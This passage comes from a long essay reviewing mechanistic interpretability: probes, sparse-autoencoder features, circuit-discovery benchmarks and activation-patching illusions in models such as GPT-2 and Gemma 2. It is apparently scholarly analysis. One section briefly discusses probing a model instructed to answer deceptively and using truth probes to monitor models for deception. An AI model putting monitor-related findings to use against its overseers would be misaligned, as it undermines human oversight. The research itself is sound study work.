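The results changed when Jiang deleted directions until no linear probe could recover the property. Two pretrained models lost 71 and 89 per cent of their original accuracy, but less than 3 per cent when the same number of random directions were deleted. This is much better evidence than the single deletions. However, the random deletions control only for the general damage of deleting so many directions, not for the loss of other properties that correlate with the target.

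The example of the two numbers also shows that whether the model uses a property is a different question from whether a given part contributes. The model uses y, but the first number contributes nothing. A theory of constitution has to answer the question about parts, so it should count only the second number as a constituent. If the data include no deletions, Harbecke's definition gives both numbers the same status.

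### Features that respond and features that change the output

A *sparse autoencoder* provides smaller candidates for constituents than a whole layer. It is a second network that approximates a layer's activity as a sum of learned directions, called *features*. There may be thousands of features, but only a few are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature, unlike many single units, will correspond to just one concept. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that this method inherits the problems of probing, including the lack of evidence about causes.

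Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the text that activates it. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) compared this with the feature's effect on what the model writes. For each feature, they calculated the twenty words or word pieces that its direction would most favour if it fed straight into the model's output. The feature's *input score* is the share of its most strongly activating words that are among these twenty. Its *output score* measures how much greatly amplifying the feature raises the model's chance of producing one of the twenty.

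One feature in Gemma 2, a language model from Google, had an input score of 0.822 for the word "primary" and related forms but an output score of only 0.000005. Another feature, in a later layer, favoured "hair". Its input score was 0 and its output score was 0.808. Moderately amplifying it led the model to write about a girl whose hair was a mess. Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of two versions of Gemma 2. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. Features in the last third tended to show the reverse. Only a few features scored highly on both.

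The early features are not necessarily inert. When Arad and colleagues strongly amplified the "primary" feature, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if it were continuing from the word "primary". The feature affected the output mostly by producing a word that tends to follow "primary" rather than "primary" itself, presumably because later layers responded to it. We would therefore expect a low output score both from a feature that acts through later layers and from one that has no effect. A feature with a high output score changes the text when someone amplifies it, but may make no difference at its normal strength.

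The scores are more useful for their intended purpose, choosing features to steer a model's output. When Arad and colleagues selected features with high output scores, steering was two to three times as effective as in an earlier benchmark by other researchers. Part of this gain came from rerunning the benchmark, since their results without selection were already better than the published ones.

### Probe accuracy compared with effects

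Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used sparse-autoencoder features to analyze a probe for truth. They instructed a version of Gemma 2 to answer deceptively when judging factual statements as true or false. They ranked 16,384 features by how closely each aligned with the probe's direction, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to a small change in the feature. The top hundred features in the two rankings had only twelve in common, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

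Deleting sixteen features that ranked highly on both lists reversed 13 per cent of the model's answers, and deleting 54 reversed 27 per cent. Deleting features that mattered only to the probe reversed 6 per cent, and deleting random features reversed 1 per cent. Tiwari and colleagues had selected the shared features partly for their expected influence on the answer, so their larger effect is unsurprising. The 6 per cent for the features that mattered only to the probe suggests that these features contribute weakly to the answer, rather than not at all. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap was smaller, with 12.2 per cent of answers reversed for the shared features and 8.5 per cent for the probe's.

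In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) examined six Pythia language models, with 160 million to 12 billion weights, at eight stages of training to see whether information that can be read from a model's activity also affects its answers. By the first stage, linear probes could already distinguish right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly in every model. Xun then pushed the activity along the probe's direction to see whether the model's preference for the right answer would increase. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and stage, this had no more effect than a push in a random direction. It made the answers worse in four early combinations and improved them in one.

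The models may still have used the information. The largest model's output barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones early in training but did so well by the end, so something in the network must have carried that information to the output. Judging by Jiang's two numbers, the push might fail even then because the direction that best lets a probe read a property need not be the one later layers depend on. Xun therefore presents the result as a test of whether a direction good for reading is also good for steering, not as proof that steering is impossible.

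Other researchers look for unused information in a model's mistakes. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment with about fifty possible answers. When the model gave a wrong answer, a probe on the final layer recovered the right one 73.9 per cent of the time. The study describes the right answer as "present but not used".

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a counterexample to this kind of inference. A language model assigns a score to every possible answer and, in the simplest setting, gives the one with the highest score. A model could always give the first answer even though the second answer's score reveals exactly which answer is right. A probe on the final layer would then be correct whenever the model was wrong, but the information would not have been lost on the way to the output, because the scores would still contain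 it.

### Unused for what?

Whether the second score in this example is idle depends on which phenomenon is being explained. If the phenomenon is giving a particular answer, the second score makes no difference, because the first is always higher. If the phenomenon is assigning probabilities to all the answers, the second score is part of the phenomenon, and whatever produces it is a constituent.

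Defenders of probing can make the same point about other unused features. A model that doesn't use tense to compare two sentences may use it to continue a story. Ravichander and colleagues themselves say that probes can help show what information is available to later tasks, even if the original task didn't require it. Elazar and colleagues' results for BERT also varied with the task. Removing information about where phrases end did no harm when the word was visible in BERT's input. When the word was hidden and had to be predicted, removing the same information lowered accuracy from 57.71 to 56.19 per cent, somewhat more than removing random directions did. Removing information about coarse parts of speech did the most damage in the eleventh layer when the word was visible, but around the third and in the twelfth when it was hidden.

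Every theory of constitution discussed so far can accept this, since each defines a constituent relative to a phenomenon. But it doesn't help Harbecke, whose definition counts φ as a constituent of recognising that two strings begin with the same letter. φ contributes nothing to that recognition, whatever else it might do.

Appealing to some other task does not always help. If deleting a feature changes none of a network's outputs on any input, the feature is inert in everything the network does. Further training might give it a role, but training changes the weights and so arguably produces a different network. Researchers can rarely show that a feature of a language model is inert on every input, because they can't try every input. They can only say that the feature made no difference to the tasks they tested.

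A feature can also acquire a role without any change to the model if someone attaches a probe. Suppose a company uses a truth probe to monitor a model for deception. The model and the probe together now detect deception, and the features the probe relies on are constituents of this phenomenon even if they have no influence on the model's answers. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, deleting the features that mattered only to the probe shifted its reading by 24 per cent, while deleting the shared features shifted it by 5 per cent, although the shared features had more effect on the model's answers.

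## Circuits in networks whose true mechanism is known

We can see from the alarm network's weights that h2 does nothing. In a language model, researchers have to search for the circuit behind a behaviour, and the search may return parts that contribute nothing. It is hard to say how often this happens because the true parts are usually unknown, so some researchers have built networks whose mechanism they know and run the search methods on those.

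### A circuit for completing sentences with a name

The best-known circuit in a language model predates most of these tests. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They measured performance by how much higher the model scored the right name than the wrong one. The difference averaged 3.56, and the model scored the right name higher 99.3 per cent of the time.

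Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and the *Name Movers* copy the remaining name to the output. To test the circuit, they switched off all the other heads by replacing each head's activity with its average over similar sentences with three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name is repeated but keeps the grammar of the sentence.

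They judged the circuit by three criteria. Let M be the whole model, C the circuit, and F the average score difference. M \ K is the model with the heads in set K switched off.

- *Faithfulness*: the circuit performs about as well as the model, so |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- *Completeness*: the two still perform alike after the same heads are switched off in both. For every set K of heads in the circuit, |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small.
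- *Minimality*: every head v in the circuit matters at least sometimes. There is some set K of other heads in the circuit for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large.

The model's score difference was 3.56 and the circuit's was 0.46 lower, so the circuit achieved 87 per cent of the model's performance. Every head passed the minimality test, with an effect of at least 1 per cent of the model's score difference. The circuit did worst on completeness. It seemed complete when Wang and colleagues chose K at random or switched off one whole group of heads, but when they searched for the worst K, they found sets for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09.

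They needed the completeness criterion because some heads in GPT-2 take over when others are switched off. When they switched off all the Name Movers, the score difference fell by only 5 per cent. They added eight of the heads that took over to the circuit as *Backup Name Movers*. A smaller circuit without the backups came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26-head circuit did, but it was easier to show that it was incomplete.

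The alarm network shows what each criterion adds, if we measure performance by whether the siren sounds. The circuit of h1, h2 and h3 is faithful even though it contains the inert unit h2. It is also complete, because it agrees with the full network whichever of its units we switch off in both. It fails only minimality, because switching off h2 never changes anything. In the other version of the network, where h1 and h2 each have a weight of ½, the circuit of h1 and h3 is faithful but incomplete. When h1 is off, the full network still detects intruders through h2, but the circuit doesn't. We can identify the right units in both networks by using the criteria together, which we could not do from the table of ordinary runs.

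### Padding and minimality

A faithful circuit can contain any number of inert components, because adding a variable that doesn't contribute to the output produces a new circuit that is just as faithful (Sun and Toneva). At the extreme, the whole network is a perfectly faithful circuit. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes the virtue of being *hard to vary*, which an explanation has if no small change to it improves the balance between accuracy and simplicity. A circuit with inert components lacks this virtue, because deleting one of them makes the circuit simpler and no less accurate.

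Wang and colleagues' minimality differs from that of a minimally sufficient condition. In their example, a model runs two identical circuits in parallel, either of which is enough for the answer. For a regularity theorist, each circuit is a minimally sufficient condition, and a condition containing both would not be minimal. Wang and colleagues count the two circuits together as minimal, because once one is off, every part of the other matters. Their minimal circuit therefore corresponds to all the entries of a minimal theory taken together. Switching off K has the same purpose as Baumgartner and Falk's requirement that every other entry be absent when one tests a factor.

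The tests also differ. A regularity theorist keeps a factor if even a single situation meets the rest of the condition but lacks the outcome. Wang and colleagues switch off a head and measure how much an average changes, so they have to decide how large a change counts. A head that determines the answer in one sentence out of ten thousand would barely affect the average.

Their measure also ignores the direction of the change. The circuit includes two heads that push the model away from the right name, which pass because switching them off makes a large difference. If the phenomenon is giving the right name, a regularity theorist would more naturally expect a sufficient condition to require that these heads be inactive than that they be active.

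### Networks compiled from programs

Tracr, a tool that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, translates a short program into the weights of a *transformer*, the type of network used in most language models. The program determines which parts of the network compute its output. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) tests a search algorithm called ACDC on two such networks. One reverses a list, and the other calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x".

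ACDC starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output. It applies activation patching to one connection at a time, using a second input that doesn't involve the task. If the network's output changes by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the connection.

ACDC recovered the circuits in the two Tracr networks poorly when Conmy and colleagues replaced activity with activity from a second input. It recovered them perfectly at every threshold above zero when they replaced activity with zero instead.

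The alarm shows one way a second input can mislead. Suppose the original input has an intruder and the second has an intruder and a technician. Then h1 is active on both, so swapping its activity changes nothing, and ACDC would delete a connection that matters. The perfect result with zeros is less impressive than it looks because most activities in a Tracr network are already zero, and replacing zero with zero can't make an idle part seem important.

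Conmy and colleagues also tested ACDC on GPT-2 small, including on the task of completing a sentence such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which human researchers had already identified as part of the circuit. By that standard, it produced no false positives. But Conmy and colleagues warn that circuits found by people probably include extraneous connections and miss important ones, so a connection's presence in such a circuit doesn't prove that it contributes.

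Conmy and colleagues also tested the search methods on control networks that lacked the trained ability. Two of ACDC's competitors could still find sub-networks that partly imitated the behaviour. They take this as a sign that these two methods are somewhat more prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

### Comparing a circuit with deliberate padding

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested whether the published circuits contain unnecessary connections. They added a random path to a circuit, removed one of the new connections, and measured how much the circuit's performance changed. Repeating this many times gave them a baseline for how much difference a presumably useless connection makes, so they did not have to choose a threshold by hand. If removing one of the circuit's original connections makes no more difference than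 this baseline, the connection is probably unnecessary.

They also tested whether the circuit is as likely to outperform the full model as the reverse (equivalence), and whether the rest of the model loses all information about the task once the circuit is removed (independence).

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr: fraction of "x" | passed | passed | passed |
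| Tracr: reversing a list | passed | passed | passed |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | failed | passed | passed |
| Completing Python documentation | failed | failed | passed |
| Completing with the right name | failed | failed | failed |
| Completing with a later year | failed | failed | failed |

In two of the four circuits discovered in trained models, Shi and colleagues could remove 20 per cent of the connections with little effect on how well the circuit approximated the model. Both GPT-2 circuits failed the minimality test, including the one that had seemed to confirm all 68 of the connections ACDC found.

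The name circuit fails here after passing Wang and colleagues' own test because the two tests differ. Wang and colleagues tested whole heads, and a head that matters can have connections that don't. They also allowed themselves to switch off other heads first, whereas Shi and colleagues remove one connection while the rest of the circuit stays in place. A connection with a backup can pass the older test and fail the newer one, so some of what Shi and colleagues call unnecessary may be backups rather than inert parts. Their test also assumes that randomly added paths do nothing, which is hard to guarantee in a trained model.

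### Networks trained to keep other components idle

Tracr's networks are poor stand-ins for trained ones because most of their weights are zero. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) used Tracr programs as blueprints for the networks in *InterpBench*, which have more realistic weights. Of its 86 networks, 85 are based on such programs and one on a simplified version of the name circuit.

Researchers assign each step of a program to a component of a new network and train the network to meet three goals. The network has to give the right output. When they swap an assigned component's activity for its activity on another input, the output has to change as it would in the program. When they do the same to an unassigned component, the output must not change. An earlier training method lacked the third goal and produced networks in which supposedly irrelevant components affected the output.

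Swapping components one at a time suggests that the training works. In 11 of the 16 main networks, swapping any component of the circuit changed almost every output. Most components outside the circuit had no effect, and none changed more than 9 per cent of outputs. However, the official circuit of one network, which repeats its input, seems to include unnecessary components, since at least one had no measurable effect.

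Other ways of switching components off gave less clear results. In a network that compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, swapping a component outside the circuit had no effect, but setting the typical outside component to zero changed 75 per cent of the outputs. Gupta and colleagues explain that their training doesn't prevent a component from adding the same fixed amount to every output. Swapping such a component changes nothing because its contribution never varies. Under Harbecke's clause (i), it would also count as redundant in ordinary runs, even though the output would be wrong without it.

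Components that have no effect when replaced one at a time can also matter when replaced together. When Gupta and colleagues gave all the outside components their average activity at once, accuracy on the classification tasks ranged from 63 to 100 per cent. In the network that calculates the fraction of "x", it fell to zero. Most of that network's answers were off by between 0.1 and 0.5, a large error for a number between 0 and 1. Gupta and colleagues point out that replacing many activities at once can push a network into unusual states. Still, the "known answer" is more secure for single swaps than for joint ones. When training 69 networks they added later, they swapped random groups of outside components to make these components less likely to substitute for one another.

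The same single-swap test on GPT-2 small illustrates why it helps to know a network's mechanism beforehand. Across 10,000 sentences, swapping a component of the name circuit changed 2.8 per cent of answers on average, compared with 0.9 per cent for a component outside it. But a quarter of the circuit's components changed 0.8 per cent of answers or less, and the median for components outside the circuit was 0.8 per cent. These components might be irrelevant to the task, or they might be backups that do nothing until others fail. We can't determine which by swapping one component at a time.

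### How often inert connections outrank genuine ones

Most search methods give every connection a score and keep those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold keeps more genuine connections but also more inert ones, so a method's false-positive rate depends on the threshold. Researchers often report the *area under the ROC curve*, which summarises performance across all thresholds in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen genuine connection scores higher than a randomly chosen inert one. The area is 1 for a perfect method and about 0.5 for guessing.

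On the 16 main InterpBench networks, ACDC did significantly better by this measure than three of the four other methods. The exception was *attribution patching* with integrated gradients. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all the swaps at once, from how steeply the output responds to small changes, instead of swapping each connection's activity in turn. This is quick but can be inaccurate, and *integrated gradients* improve the estimate by averaging the steepness over several points between the old activity and the new. Plain attribution patching did worst. A randomly chosen ACDC result is better than a randomly chosen result for plain attribution patching about 91 per cent of the time.

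Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared a wider range of methods. They trained one network of the InterpBench kind for the name task and also tested the methods on ordinary language models. For those models, where nobody knows the true circuit, they first define faithfulness as a ratio:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the score difference between two answers, N is the full network, and ∅ is the network with everything switched off. An f of 1 means that the circuit matches the network. They calculate f for circuits containing from 0.1 per cent of the connections to all of them, and measure its average distance from 1, where lower is better.

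The middle column of the table gives one minus the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that an inert connection outranks a genuine one in the network whose true mechanism is known.

| Method | Inert outranks genuine | Distance from GPT-2 small on the name task |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching, integrated over activities | 19% | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching, average activity as replacement | 22% | 0.29 |
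| Learning which connections to keep | 26% | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching, activity from another input | 27% | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching, integrated over inputs | 29% | 0.03 |
| Comparing activities without intervening | 29% | 0.42 |
| Attribution patching of single neurons, integrated | 38% | 0.27 |
| Random scores | 56% | 0.75 |
| Swapping each connection's activity in turn | 72% | 0.02 |

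Even the best method ranks an inert connection above a genuine one about a fifth of the time. Small error rates matter because there are so many inert connections. According to Conmy and colleagues, the name circuit contains 1,041 of the roughly 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small. If all 1,041 were genuine, a false-positive rate of 3.4 per cent would add about as many inert connections as there are genuine ones.

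The last row is the most surprising because swapping each connection's activity directly measures what attribution patching only estimates. Swapping produced the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 but a ranking well below chance in the known-answer network. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, because the method is slow, and note that the effect of removing one connection may not predict the effect of removing several. Small differences in the middle column mean little, because there is only one known-answer network and random scores average 0.44 instead of 0.5.

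In this table, however, faithfulness is a poor guide to correctness. Attribution patching with average activity had the second-best ranking in the network whose mechanism is known, but was ten times as far from GPT-2's behaviour as the leading methods. Part of the mismatch may come from comparing two different networks.

Averaging over circuit sizes does penalise some padding. If a method ranks h2 above h1 and h3 in the alarm, its small circuits include the inert h2 in place of parts that matter, and they perform badly. But once a circuit contains everything that matters, further inert parts carry no penalty. Mueller and colleagues regard their treatment of minimality as useful mainly for comparing methods, and less so as an absolute measure.

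A 2025 competition improved the scores on ordinary models. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes eight new methods from three teams. One team averaged the scores from several existing methods, which raised the average of f over circuit sizes on GPT-2's name task from 2.30, the best earlier result, to 2.43. An average above 1 means that the circuits prefer the right name more strongly than the model does, so a circuit can score higher by leaving out parts that work against the answer, even if they belong to the model's actual mechanism.

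Another team recalculated the scores on different samples of the data and discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples. This should help remove inert connections in particular, since their estimated effects should fluctuate around zero. The method matched or slightly improved on the best earlier distances for several tasks, but on one multiple-choice task its distance was 0.45, against 0.09 for the best earlier method. Arad and colleagues report no results for any of the new methods on the known-answer network, so the competition doesn't show whether the new circuits contain fewer inert connections.

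### The cost of finding a minimal circuit

Wang and colleagues would have had to test every subset of their 26 heads, about 67 million, to prove that the heads were complete. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. Sun and Toneva cite a 2025 result by Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham that finding minimal circuits is intractable, which means that computer scientists don't expect any algorithm, even one that avoids checking every subset, to solve every case in a reasonable time as networks grow. Sun and Toneva therefore leave minimality out of their definition of a circuit. Minimal circuits can still be easy to find in particular networks, such as the alarm.

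Finding one minimally sufficient condition in a table of runs takes much less computation, because a regularity theorist has to test each member only once. A member needed in a longer condition is still needed after other members are removed, because the shorter condition holds in more situations. The full list of alternative conditions that clause (ii) requires can still be enormous.

Ablating units one at a time can make inert parts look necessary. Suppose we add two units to the alarm, both of which copy x4, and connect them to the output with weights of 5 and −5. When a technician is present, switching off the first silences the siren even if there is smoke, and switching off the second makes it sound for no reason. A search that removes one unit at a time will therefore keep both. But switching off both never changes the output, because their contributions always cancel out.

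Finding such a pair among GPT-2's 144 heads would require testing 10,296 pairs, and larger groups can cancel in the same way. Wang and colleagues' criteria don't distinguish the circuit of h1 and h3 from the circuit that also includes the two cancelling units either, because both are faithful, complete and minimal.

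## When patching makes an inactive direction matter

In the alarm network, switching off h1 and h2 one at a time showed that only h1 helps detect intruders. Interventions like these are the usual way to break up a spurious regularity. But an intervention can produce activity that never occurs when the network runs normally, and an inert part may then look like a constituent.

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) found this problem in a refined form of activation patching that replaces a component's activity along only one direction.

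### Directions and subspaces

Suppose a layer has three units. We can treat their activities on any input, h1, h2 and h3, as the coordinates of a point in space, and we can picture a direction as a line through that space. The direction (1, 0, 0) is the h1 axis. The direction (1, 1, 0) lies halfway between the h1 and h2 axes, and a point's position along it depends on the sum h1 + h2. Several directions together span a *subspace*, such as the plane that contains every combination of h1 and h2. A layer with thousands of units works the same way, with thousands of coordinates.

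Researchers study directions because one concept may be spread over many units. To patch along a direction, they run the network on two inputs and measure how far the activity extends along the direction in each run. They then shift the activity in one run along the direction until this measurement matches the other run's, and leave everything at right angles to the direction unchanged.

Researchers often look for a promising direction with *distributed alignment search*, a method by Atticus Geiger and colleagues. It adjusts a direction step by step until patching along it changes the output the way a change in the concept would. The method therefore selects directions for their effect under patching, whether or not the network uses them in ordinary runs.

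### A patch that works through a silent unit

Makelov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a tiny network. Its input is a number x, its hidden activity (h1, h2, h3) is (x, 0, x), and its output is 2·h2 + h3, which equals x. h1 copies the input but is *disconnected*, because its weight in the output is zero. h2 has a weight of 2 but is *dormant*, because its activity is always 0. Only h3 carries x to the output.

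Now patch along (1, 1, 0), from a run with input x′ into a run with input x. The sum h1 + h2 is x in one run and x′ in the other, so the patch has to change the sum by x′ − x. The direction involves h1 and h2 equally, so each of them shifts by half of that, and the hidden activity becomes

((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x).

The output is 2·(x′ − x)/2 + x, which equals x′. The table shows this patch and several others for x = 1 and x′ = 5.

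| Run | h1 | h2 | h3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1, no patch | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5, no patch | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, h3 patched | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, h1 patched | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 1, h2 patched | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 1, h1 and h2 both patched in full | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 1, patched along (1, 1, 0) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Patching along (1, 1, 0) works as well as patching h3, even though it leaves h3 unchanged. A direction passes this test if its activity differs between the two inputs and moving along it changes the output. Here the difference comes from h1 and the effect from h2. When the input goes from 1 to 5 in ordinary runs, h1 rises by 4, which doesn't affect the output, and h2 doesn't change. The patch divides the 4 equally between h1 and h2, so h2 changes by 2, and this changes the output.

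Three checks expose this. The first is to remove the disconnected part of the direction and patch along what remains, which is h2 alone. This does nothing, because h2 is 0 in both runs. The second is to patch h1 and h2 in full, which also does nothing, because each takes a value it would ordinarily have. The third is to look at h2, which is 2 after the original patch but 0 in every ordinary run.

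### The same pattern in GPT-2

Besides attention heads, a language model contains *MLP layers*, which are ordinary layers of hidden units. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 hidden units but passes on only 768 numbers, so its activity can change in at least 2,304 independent directions without affecting the rest of the model. These directions make up the layer's *null space*. Any direction in the layer is the sum of a part in the null space, which is disconnected from the output, and a remainder that can affect the output.

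Makelov and colleagues examined how the model completes sentences with the right name, which depends partly on whether the repeated name came first or second. Wang and colleagues' work on the name circuit had found no significant contribution from the MLP in layer 8. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless searched both that MLP and the *residual stream*, the running total to which every head and MLP adds its output, for a direction in each that carries the order of the names. They then patched between sentences that differed only in this order. The table shows how much patching reduced the model's preference for the right name and how often the model switched to the wrong name. A reduction of 100 per cent means that the preference was removed on average.

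| What they patched | MLP: preference reduced | MLP: answers switched | Residual stream: preference reduced | Residual stream: answers switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The direction found | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| All the activity | −8% | 0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction behaves like (1, 1, 0) in the tiny network. Removing a part that has no effect by itself eliminates most of the direction's effect, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens the model's preference for the right name. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks, although "disconnected" has a looser meaning there. Every direction in the residual stream matters to some later part of the model, so Makelov and colleagues removed only the part that three important Name Mover heads can't read.

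*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that patching the residual-stream direction also has a larger effect than patching all the activity, so a larger effect alone doesn't show that a direction is spurious. The MLP result is more suspicious because patching the whole layer has only a tiny effect, with the opposite sign.

Makelov and colleagues searched an MLP with random weights in the same way and found a direction with an even stronger effect than the original one. Such a direction evidently doesn't depend on anything the MLP has learned. They expect to find one in any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

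They found a similar pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL, a larger model. Patching along a direction could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", but the effect disappeared without the disconnected part. They also showed that a popular method for editing facts in a model's weights is approximately equivalent to an intervention on one direction. This would explain an earlier finding that the method can change a fact by editing a layer that doesn't seem to store it. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where the fact was stored.

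### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues describe directions like the one in the MLP as interpretability illusions. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the term and regard the directions as real facts about how networks represent information. Geiger also co-authored the conference version of the paper he was replying to.

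Wu and colleagues argue that the tiny network has more than one correct description. Let s be h1 + h2 and let d be h2 − h1. Then 2·h2 equals s + d, so the output is s + d + h3. In ordinary runs this is x − x + x, so on this description the network carries x to the output twice and cancels one copy. Patching along (1, 1, 0) replaces s and leaves d and h3 unchanged, so the output becomes x′ − x + x. Patching h3 gives x − x + x′. There is no algebraic reason to prefer either description.

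Makelov and colleagues accept this for the tiny network. For GPT-2, they reply that strong contributions are unlikely to cancel almost exactly in one MLP after another, and that the random weights produced such a direction without training. Their reply is convincing as a claim about what the model learned, but weaker as a claim about what the MLP contains, because a cancelling pair would still be there if it arose by accident.

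Wu and colleagues also argue that the check for disconnected parts rules out h3, the one unit that everyone agrees is responsible for the output. The direction (0, 0, 1) has a disconnected part, and removing it leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, patching along the remainder moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20 per cent of the original effect.

This is less damaging than it looks, because Makelov and colleagues patch along the line on which the remainder lies, which means rescaling the remainder to length 1. Without rescaling, the same formula gives (1, 1, 0) only 40 per cent of its effect, and the check would rank the two directions the wrong way round. With rescaling, both directions keep their full effect, because both remainders lie along (0, 2, 1), and patching along that line transfers the output itself. Rescaling therefore removes the loss, although Wu and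 colleagues say it would strengthen their objection. But the check can't distinguish the two directions if the component under test includes h3. If the component contains only h1 and h2, the check works, since what remains of (1, 1) is h2. GPT-2 resembles this second case, because the information about the names bypasses the MLP through the residual stream. But the check then depends on how the network is divided into components. Makelov and colleagues defend the usual division on the grounds that heads and MLPs do different kinds of work.

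The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they switched 4 per cent of answers through the MLP and 70 per cent through the residual stream. They take the 4 per cent as a failure to find any relevant structure, and point out that the preference measure can fall by half when the probability of an answer drops only from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually share a task, so three of them with effects of this size could together switch the answer. At 4 per cent, the MLP direction rarely controls the answer. But the example needs only a direction with an effect that the whole layer lacks, and the effect was 46.7 per cent for the direction and −8 per cent for the layer.

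Wu and colleagues' criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger. The search for each direction used a single pair of facts, so the direction probably wouldn't work for other pairs. This objection doesn't apply to the name task, where the test sentences had new names and wording.

Part of the disagreement is about whether the patch intervenes on s alone or on h1 and h2 together. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, show why one has to settle such questions in advance. In their example, a researcher who believes that A causes B rejects each experiment as badly done until one gives the result she predicted, so no experiment could have proved her wrong. The same problem arises when someone waits to see a patch's result before accepting it as a clean test of a direction.

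### Activity outside the normal range

The value of 2 for h2 is an extreme case of a common side effect of patching. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometrical reason for it. Suppose a layer's normal activity fills a circle of radius r. If a patch combines the horizontal position of one point with the vertical position of another, the result can lie r√2 from the centre, outside the circle. With enough patches, some results will fall outside any shape except a box aligned with the axes. Grant and colleagues tested three popular methods, including a version of distributed alignment search, and all three produced activity outside the normal range.

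They call such a departure harmless if it lies in directions that don't affect later computation, and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway. In one of their examples, a network assigns an input to class A if any of three hidden units is active. Ordinary A inputs activate the first or second unit, but never the third. A researcher tries to turn B inputs into A inputs by adding the average difference between the two classes. For one kind of B input, this makes the network output A, but only by activating the third unit. If the researcher restricts the patched activity to mixtures of ordinary A activity, the third unit stays inactive and the network no longer outputs A.

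Unusual activity may also have no visible effect in the situations a researcher tests but change the answer in others. Grant and colleagues therefore modified the search to penalise patched activity that lies far from normal activity. In a language model with seven billion weights, the penalty reduced this distance without making the patches less accurate. They warn that it doesn't rule out hidden pathways, and they have no general way to tell which departures from normal activity are harmful.

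*reward-lens* (2026) describes software that, as a rule of thumb, flags patched activity more than about two standard deviations from the component's normal activity. If the patch's effect is less than a tenth of the difference between the two original runs, the software labels the departure harmless. Otherwise, it labels the departure pernicious. This rule would catch the patch along (1, 1, 0), but it would give the same label to a genuine constituent with unusually strong activity.

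Researchers can't simply forbid unusual activity either, because parts that always go together can't be separated without leaving the normal range. In the tiny network, h1 and h3 are equal in every ordinary run, so patching h3 alone also produces a combination that never normally occurs, (1, 0, 5). Switching off h1 in the alarm while h2 stays on, which was the test that separated those two units, produces an abnormal combination too.

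### Mappings that fit any algorithm

Researchers often use patching to test whether a network implements a particular algorithm. They map each variable of the algorithm to some part of the network's activity, swap that part between runs, and see whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. Distributed alignment search uses linear maps, in which a variable corresponds to one or more directions.

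Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a restriction of this kind, any algorithm for a task passes the test on any network that solves the task, because some map makes the two match perfectly. The proof assumes that no layer loses information about the input, that every layer can still lead to every output, that the network has enough structure to accommodate the algorithm's steps, and that the possible inputs can be listed, as sentences can. If a layer retains everything about the input, a sufficiently flexible map can compute the algorithm's next step and select activity that produces the right output, so the map does the computing that the researcher attributes to the network.

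Swaps can give the predicted answers even when the network can't solve the task. Sutter and colleagues found non-linear maps that made every swap give the predicted answer in language models with random weights, which can't complete sentences with the right name. Linear maps came close only in the fully trained model. The non-linear map also failed when the test sentences contained names that weren't in its training data, much as a probe fails when it has only memorised its examples.

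Testing on new names and allowing only linear maps are therefore useful safeguards, but neither rules out Makelov and colleagues' case, because (1, 1, 0) is a linear direction and their direction in GPT-2 worked for new names. *Parasite Features* (2026) treats their case as an instance of a wider class and proves that any pair of directions that meets three assumptions will pass this kind of test.

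### What ordinary runs would show

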